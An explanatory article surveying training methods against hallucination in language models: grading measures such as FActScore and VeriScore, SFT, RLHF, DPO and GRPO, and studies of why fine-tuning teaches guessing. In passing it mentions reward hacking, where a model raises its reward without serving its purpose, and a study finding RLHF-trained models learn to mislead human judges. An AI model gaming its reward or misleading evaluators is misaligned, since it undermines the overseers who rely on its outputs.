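# Reinforcement learning as a way to reduce hallucination in language models

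## Hallucination and the training methods used against it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pre-training), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Neither stage guarantees that the output is true. Language models give wrong dates, credit inventions to the wrong people and describe events that never happened, in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. This is usually called hallucination.

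Reinforcement learning gives a program a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts the program to make high-reward attempts more likely. To reduce hallucination, researchers have a model answer questions, check the answers, and reward correct answers more than wrong ones. Many researchers adopted this approach in 2025. Before that, most training against hallucination used either example answers for the model to imitate or pairs of answers with one marked as better. Whether the newer approach works better depends a good deal on how one defines and measures hallucination, and the published numbers are easy to misread on both points.

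### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the text given to the model. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from creative writing, where the invention is deliberate.

The definition covers two kinds of failure that need different checks. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, someone asks about Thomas Edison's main contributions, and the model answers that he developed the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. This answer fails on factuality, which is the agreement of an answer with the world. In the second, the model has to summarize a short passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region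 of central Africa, but its summary places the origin in central African mountain ranges. This answer fails on faithfulness, which is the agreement of an answer with a text supplied in the prompt. A checker needs outside knowledge to catch the Edison error but only the passage to catch the Nile error. A faithful summary can still be factually wrong, because it repeats any mistake in the passage that it covers.

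Many papers use the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" instead, and not always in the same sense. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), researchers coined the terms for tasks such as summarization. An intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source text, and an extrinsic one added something that the source could not confirm. In that older sense, an extrinsic hallucination can be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the source does not mention. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treats factuality separately. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also define extrinsic hallucination by the training data, but they measure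 whether retrieved documents support the answer. This tests factuality, and most of the training papers use some version of it. So from here on, "extrinsic" will mean a failure of factuality, and "intrinsic" a failure of faithfulness.

### Two hallucination rates

For short answers the hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly. A grader sorts each answer into one of three bins (correct, wrong, or abstention, meaning that the model declined, for example with "I don't know"), and the shares add up:

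$$\text{accuracy} + \text{hallucination rate} + \text{abstention rate} = 1$$

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has a hallucination rate of 0 and an accuracy of 0. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Two models may both have a hallucination rate of 30%, while the first answers the remaining 70% of questions correctly and the second answers 10% correctly and declines 60%. A paper therefore has to report at least two of the three shares (correct, wrong and declined), since the third follows from them. The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. The second model got 75% of the questions it attempted wrong, so a paper that divides by attempts would report a rate of 75% instead of 30%.

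For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues compute it as one minus factual precision, which is the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports. A model that refuses every question makes no claims, so its rate is zero divided by zero, and the measure's designer has to decide how to score it. A model that writes one safe sentence per question gets a rate of 0% while saying very little. Evaluations of long answers should therefore also report the number of correct claims and the share of prompts the model answered.

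### Grading a long answer

A biography of 150 words may contain thirty or forty separate facts, some right and some wrong, and a single verdict on the whole would throw most of that away. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even the sentence is too large a unit. Their method splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and then looks for support for each of them in a chosen source of knowledge. For an answer $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$, the score is

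$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answered. The definition assumes that support is never a matter of debate, that every fact has equal weight, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. They asked three commercial systems of the time for the lives of 183 people and paid human annotators to split and check the results, at about $4 per biography. They also built an automatic version, with a retriever that finds Wikipedia passages and a language model that judges each fact, and its estimates of a system's score came within 2% of the human figure.

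The systems are long obsolete, but their results show how much scores depend on the scoring rules. ChatGPT scored 58.3 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0 and 42.3, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. Zero is a harsh score for a refusal, since it treats "I don't know" the same as a biography in which every line is false. The third system, PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5. More than half of its lost points came from facts that annotators had marked as irrelevant to the prompt, not from unsupported ones. One minus factual precision is therefore only a rough measure of falsehood, even when careful humans do the annotation.

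FActScore also suits biographies better than most other writing. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that FActScore extracts everything from a text, including unverifiable advice, examples and figures of speech, and counts these against the model. It also leaves pronouns unresolved, so a checker may receive a claim about "his" film credits without knowing whose they are. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence together with a few neighbouring ones so that each claim makes sense alone. It then searches Google for each claim, collects up to ten results, and has a language model judge whether they support it.

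VeriScore's formula also deals with the one-safe-sentence problem. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $|C|$ the number of all extracted claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full marks on completeness. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

with $F_1@K = 0$ if no claim has support. Suppose $K$ is 20. An answer with one claim, and that one supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, and scores about 0.10. An answer with twenty claims of which fifteen have support scores 0.75. A refusal scores 0. Song and colleagues set $K$ for each kind of task to the median number of claims across all the answers in the comparison, so a score from one comparison does not carry over to another with different models in it.

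Neither measure establishes that a claim is false. Annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with the search results retrieved for them, and found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so the great majority of unsupported claims in this sample were ones that ten search results could not settle. A 45% "hallucination rate" on such a measure therefore does not mean that 45% of the claims are untrue. The distinction matters even more when a measure like this is used as the verifier, the program or model that checks answers during training and produces the reward.

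### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to change a model's answers is to show it better ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a developer collects prompts with target answers and trains the model to reproduce the targets. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to lower:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

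Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its target answer from the dataset $D$, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The loss for one answer is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct token. A target token adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9.

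The targets need not come from people. As a baseline method for reducing hallucination, Chen, Asai and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the model itself, graded them for factuality, and fine-tuned the model on the best one. The other seven were not used, as is typical of SFT. The loss has no term for wrong answers, which become less likely only as the target becomes more likely. The loss also does not depend on whether the target is true or whether the model had any basis for producing it. Another problem, raised by Cui and colleagues, is that the model continues from the target's tokens during training but from its own in use, so an early mistake puts it in a situation that training never covered.

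### Learning from human feedback, and the KL penalty

Researchers used reinforcement learning on language models before the recent work on hallucination. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure behind InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers fine-tune the model on those answers. Next, labelers rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers had earlier used the idea on simulated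 robots and Atari games.

RLHF was already associated with less hallucination. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. This result measures faithfulness to the prompt, and because GPT-3 had gone through none of the three training steps, the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The reward model also predicted what labelers would prefer, which is related to what is true but not the same.

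Training of this kind usually pursues the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward $r$ of answers that the current model produces. The right-hand term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a language model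 that moves too far from the reference can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues add that, in work on hallucination, the penalty helps to preserve the starting model's correct answers while the reward makes wrong ones less likely.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective without a reward model and without sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is the main form of preference tuning in the literature on hallucination. A developer samples two answers to each prompt, usually from the starting model, and has someone or something mark the better one. The result is a fixed set of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training then lowers

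$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where the average runs over the triples and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity $h(y)$ is a log-ratio: it is positive if the current model gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one.

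The formula comes from solving the penalized objective on paper. For a given reward, the best possible model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

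$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of preferences, puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This depends only on the difference between the rewards, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. The result is the loss above, with the model's own log-ratios replacing the reward.

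At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. Unlike SFT, DPO acts directly on the rejected answer, but only relative to the preferred one. The loss can therefore fall even when both probabilities drop, provided the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

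### Group relative policy optimization

PPO needs an additional network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes that network. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. Most of the recent work on hallucination uses GRPO or a close variant.

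One training step runs as follows. The current model, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt. A verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which states how far the answer lies above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

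Then it assigns to each token $t$ of answer $i$ the value

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

and adjusts the model to raise the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the group:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_1 + \dots + U_G}{G}\right], \qquad U_i = \frac{u_{i,1} + u_{i,2} + \dots + u_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}$$

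Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The objective favors making every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops improving once a token in an above-average answer is 20% more likely than before, or one in a below-average answer is 20% less likely. The penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$ is computed for each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if the current probability is double the reference, and 0.31 if it is half.

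For example, a model could be asked who developed the first practical telephone and generate four answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Thomas Edison | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Guglielmo Marconi | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| I don't know | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

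The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each deviation by it gives the last column. The update makes "Bell" more likely and the other three answers less likely. The honest abstention gets the same negative value as the two false answers, a flaw that rewards for admitting uncertainty are meant to correct.

If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Cui and colleagues list this among GRPO's weaknesses, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. In mathematics, these groups mostly waste computing time. They are more of a problem for hallucination, because the questions a model always gets wrong are the ones where we most want it to stop guessing, and a plain right/wrong reward gives it no incentive to stop.

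The algorithm called GRPO varies between papers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question with $\beta = 0.04$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model, describes training with 16 answers per question and $\beta = 0.001$. The developers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close only to a recent version of itself. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses no KL penalty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, do not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the table would be 0.75 and −0.25.

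### Online, offline, and what changed in 2025

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call it "an offline RL algorithm". Both descriptions are defensible, because DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF but never samples an answer or computes a reward during training. The claim that "reinforcement learning beats DPO" makes no sense under the second usage, so the terms need definitions. Here, DPO counts as preference tuning, an offline method, because it learns from answers collected beforehand. "Online reinforcement learning" means training on answers that the current model produces and a verifier scores during training. GRPO and the PPO stage of RLHF are both online in this sense.

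Online training, which samples answers from the current model, may work better than offline training, which samples them only from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two by fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers. They did about equally well early on, but the online version later pulled clearly ahead on two mathematics benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the starting model's samples becoming less like the current model's output as training proceeds. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still. These results all come from mathematics, where a model can work its way to an answer, and they may not carry over to facts that a model either absorbed in pre-training or did not.

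Answers in mathematics can also be checked quickly and exactly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule compares the final answer with the known solution, or a computer runs the code against tests. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 used such rules for reasoning tasks. They avoided learned reward models there because they had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without serving the reward's purpose. A page of prose about a historical figure has no answer key, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that factuality in long answers fits neither RLVR nor RLHF. They present their own work as the first online recipe for it. That claim should be read narrowly, because Chen, Asai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liang and others among earlier uses of reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. The recent work is new in training online with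 a reward that depends on whether the answer is factually correct, but its algorithm is not new. Speed had been part of the obstacle, because the original VeriScore program needed about two minutes to check one answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to cut that to under five seconds before they could use it in training.

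## Why training on correct answers can teach a model to guess

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, argued that truthful models need reinforcement learning because the loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not depend on whether a model had any basis for its answer. The news site The Decoder summarized the talk. Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, made the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

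### Schulman's argument

In this literature a model "knows" an answer if it reliably gives that answer when asked. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever writes the target answers does not know which facts the model picked up in pre-training.
2. A correct target that the model does not know trains it to assert things without knowledge.
3. A refusal as the target, on a question that the model could have answered, trains it to withhold what it knows.
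4. A model can estimate, at least for simple questions, whether it knows the answer, and a reward for its own answers can teach it to act on that estimate.

In one of Schulman's examples, a developer fine-tunes a model on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the target "Sci-Fi". If the pre-training text contained this fact, the model learns to answer correctly using what it already knows. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the target "Solo", but the pre-training text did not contain the answer. Although the target is true, the model has no knowledge to support it, so it learns to supply a name even when it doesn't know the answer.

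According to Goldberg, a model trained to give an answer it doesn't know may memorize that one pair of question and answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. If the model is trained with a reward instead, he argues, made-up answers will mostly be wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

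Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model, rather than a person, writes the targets for a smaller one, as with Alpaca, a set of instructions answered by an OpenAI model. The smaller model has stored fewer facts, so more of the targets contain facts it lacks.

### What unfamiliar targets teach

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues directly tested the claim about unknown targets. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, so the numbers are dated, but the design is still useful. They call a question unfamiliar if the pre-trained model does badly on it after seeing a few worked examples. For TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they measured how little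 probability the model gave to the correct letter.

Their hypothesis is that a model cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. They call the best such strategy an intelligent "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target (or the reward function) for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. In SFT it is the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples.

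Kang, Wallace and colleagues built two training sets from MMLU that differed only in the target answers for unfamiliar questions. In one set these targets were spread evenly over the four letters, and in the other they were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's answers drifted towards the mix of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, which is what Schulman predicted. In the conference version of the paper (2025), they report the same TriviaQA pattern for another model, Mistral 7B. They also concede that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar.

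Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that if training adjusts all of a model's weights, the model can store the new fact, as it does in pre-training, and its answer is then no longer a guess. These experiments cannot settle that objection because Kang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

### What new facts do to old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models that do learn the new facts begin to give wrong answers to questions they previously got right. That paper is also dated by now, but in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt its experiment with somewhat newer models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) and reproduced the finding.

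The design depends on SLiCK, a probing method from the 2024 paper. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times, each time after three randomly chosen worked examples. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if every answer is correct and "Unknown" if none is. They discarded the two categories in between. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

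Accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model absorbed the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the model trained without the unknown facts. The figures below are for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Earlier research had suggested that the two main components of a language model, attention layers and feed-forward layers, play different parts in storing facts.

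| Weights trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

A model can store the new facts, as the objectors said, but the damage occurred as it memorized them, so Goldberg was wrong to call memorization harmless.

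Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why learning one fact can destroy another: Schulman's (the model copies the habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer), a shortage of storage capacity, and interference between similar facts. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points at any scale. This difference supports the interference explanation, because a capacity shortage should have done similar damage in both cases, and so, they argue, should a copied habit of answering.

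They then replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers, using 10,000 places per condition. The loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the fully name-like places. This matched the order of how closely the untrained model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities. Their explanation treats the model as a memory that pairs a vector for each place with a direction for its answer. One training step on a new place with answer $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

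$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the vectors of the two places, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the two countries, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the two places have similar vectors. The identifier's vector overlaps little with Milan's, so Milan stays in Italy. The authors describe this account as qualitative: it predicts which facts suffer more, not by how much.

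The interference result weakens Schulman's argument less than it may seem to. Kaplan and colleagues count as hallucinations only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, and all their held-out questions were of that kind. Schulman was mainly worried about questions that the model could never answer, which Kang and colleagues tested. The habit of guessing might also carry over more easily to questions that resemble the training examples, which would produce a similar ordering. The interference result is good evidence about why models forget, but it does not show that training on unknown targets leaves a model's readiness to guess unchanged.

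Their remedy is self-distillation, and it needs no reinforcement learning. They fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts only, freeze a copy as the "teacher", and continue on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

where $L_{\text{distill}}$ is a KL penalty for moving away from the teacher's token probabilities and $\lambda$ is 1. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as under ordinary SFT (the gap was under 1.5 points). Penalties on changes to the weights themselves did not come close. If a developer does not want the model to learn new facts at all, training only the attention layers also works, as the table shows.

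The same remedies also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where the problem was milder. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. Self-distillation also did slightly better than ordinary SFT on a test of instruction following.

This complicates any comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. Self-distillation uses the KL penalty that is standard in RLHF, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, but without sampling or scoring any answers. If a model trained with rewards and a KL penalty retains more knowledge than one trained with plain SFT, the penalty may explain part of the difference. A fair test would add the penalty to the SFT baseline too. But self-distillation doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know".

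### Relabeling the unknown questions

Schulman assumes that the person writing the target answers doesn't know which questions the model can already answer. This is usually true, but a developer can find out by testing the model. R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known supervised method for addressing the problem, does this with the training questions. It keeps the correct answer as the target when the model answers correctly and changes the target to "I don't know" when it doesn't. Later papers on reinforcement learning use R-Tuning as a baseline, so its scores are best considered alongside theirs.

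Kang and colleagues tested a similar method on TriviaQA. They trained one model to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar training question, and another to give that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and declined more often as the questions became less familiar. The second declined about equally often regardless of familiarity, so it withheld answers it could have given, as Schulman's premise about refusals predicts. The experiment also supports his assumption that a model has some usable signal of what it knows, because the first model declined selectively on questions it had never seen in training.

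The labels describe the model at the moment of the probe, and training then changes the model. If the model loses an answer that the probe marked as known, training still pushes it to assert the answer it has lost. If it picks up a fact from other training data after the probe marked that fact as unknown, the "I don't know" label trains it to withhold the fact. The two errors that Schulman described therefore return as the labels go out of date. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on facts that the probe had marked as known dropped by about 15 points from its peak within a single fine-tuning run. Their targets were answers, not refusals, so the loss under R-Tuning could be smaller.

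A developer can probe the model again, but this takes a lot of compute. At 20 answers per question, one pass over 16,000 questions takes 320,000 answers. GRPO does a similar amount of sampling as part of ordinary training, and each group of sampled answers in effect probes the model again. An R-Tuning developer who relabeled the data after every few updates would be doing most of what online reinforcement learning does.

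Even a fresh probe can mislead. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was being described. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of recent commercial and open models, error rates in the names-only setting ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even where the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly in isolation. A probe would correctly mark those facts as known, but the model failed to use them when it had to compare two people.

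### Whether a reward avoids the problem

Kang and colleagues also trained models with PPO, and here the result depended entirely on the reward. Both of their reward functions gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct therefore earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

A random pick among four options earns −1.75 on average. When abstaining earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, the model increasingly abstained instead. With that reward, answering earns more than abstaining on average only if $p$, the probability of being correct, is above 0.6. So Goldberg's expectation that a model under reinforcement learning will eventually learn to abstain holds only if the reward makes abstaining worthwhile. Kalai and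 colleagues (2025) similarly argue that benchmark grading rewards guessing.

Goldberg also noted that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. He suggested starting with some supervised examples of abstention, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. Schulman proposed the same approach, so he was not arguing for dropping SFT altogether.

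One reader of Goldberg's essay cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where the models made things up more often after the PPO stage than after SFT alone. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The result counts against the claim that RLHF reduces hallucination in general. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, because it concerns faithfulness, and Goldberg restricts the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. The reward was also poorly suited to reducing hallucination. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that a reward model trained on rankings gives no useful signal of how much more correct the preferred answer is, and that labelers often lack the information to check a claim.

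The reward model has a further weakness, which follows from Schulman's reasoning. It too learns from labels that people or programs supply, and some of those labels concern facts it has not learned. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to tell correct answers from wrong ones. When all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct answers, the reward model rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including the wrong ones. When they were all wrong answers, it rated unfamiliar answers as wrong.

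They argued that overrating is the more harmful error because it rewards the language model for making things up. They tested this on biographies and on plots of books and films. They used FActScore to grade sample answers, with +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one, and trained reward models to predict these scores. The "standard" reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which contained facts that Llama 2 7B had not learned. The "conservative" one learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which unfamiliar material was mostly wrong and so scored low.

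| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Switching from the standard reward model to the conservative one brought a larger gain than switching from SFT to PPO with the standard one. The SFT model is a weak baseline because it learned from reference texts regardless of what Llama 2 knew. Kang and colleagues did not try the supervised alternative of rewriting each biography to leave out unfamiliar details, which they considered too expensive. The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, though its answers on obscure subjects were noticeably vaguer. Asked about "Sam and Friends", an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named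 Jimmy. The PPO model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, and the "short films" part was also wrong.

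## Preference tuning for factual accuracy

Most preference data records which of two answers a rater liked better, and raters seldom look up every claim. Reward models and direct preference optimization (DPO) both learn from such data. If raters like long and confident answers, training on their choices will make the model produce more such answers, whether or not they are true. Researchers using DPO to reduce hallucination therefore replaced the rater's preference with a fact check.

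### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors lower a text's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on such ratings discourages refusals more than factual errors.

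Crowdworkers also miss errors, especially in confident prose. In a second experiment, Hosking and his co-authors told models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked 300 examples per error type themselves. The crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation of 0.68), but this could be partly because better answers sound more assured.

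Later work found the same bias elsewhere. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the human ratings used for RLHF are biased against expressions of uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence, whether it was the better or worse answer in its pair. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people judged a model's answers less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF. These studies used older models, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length overview, still lists biases towards confident answers and towards wordy ones among the common errors in preference data.

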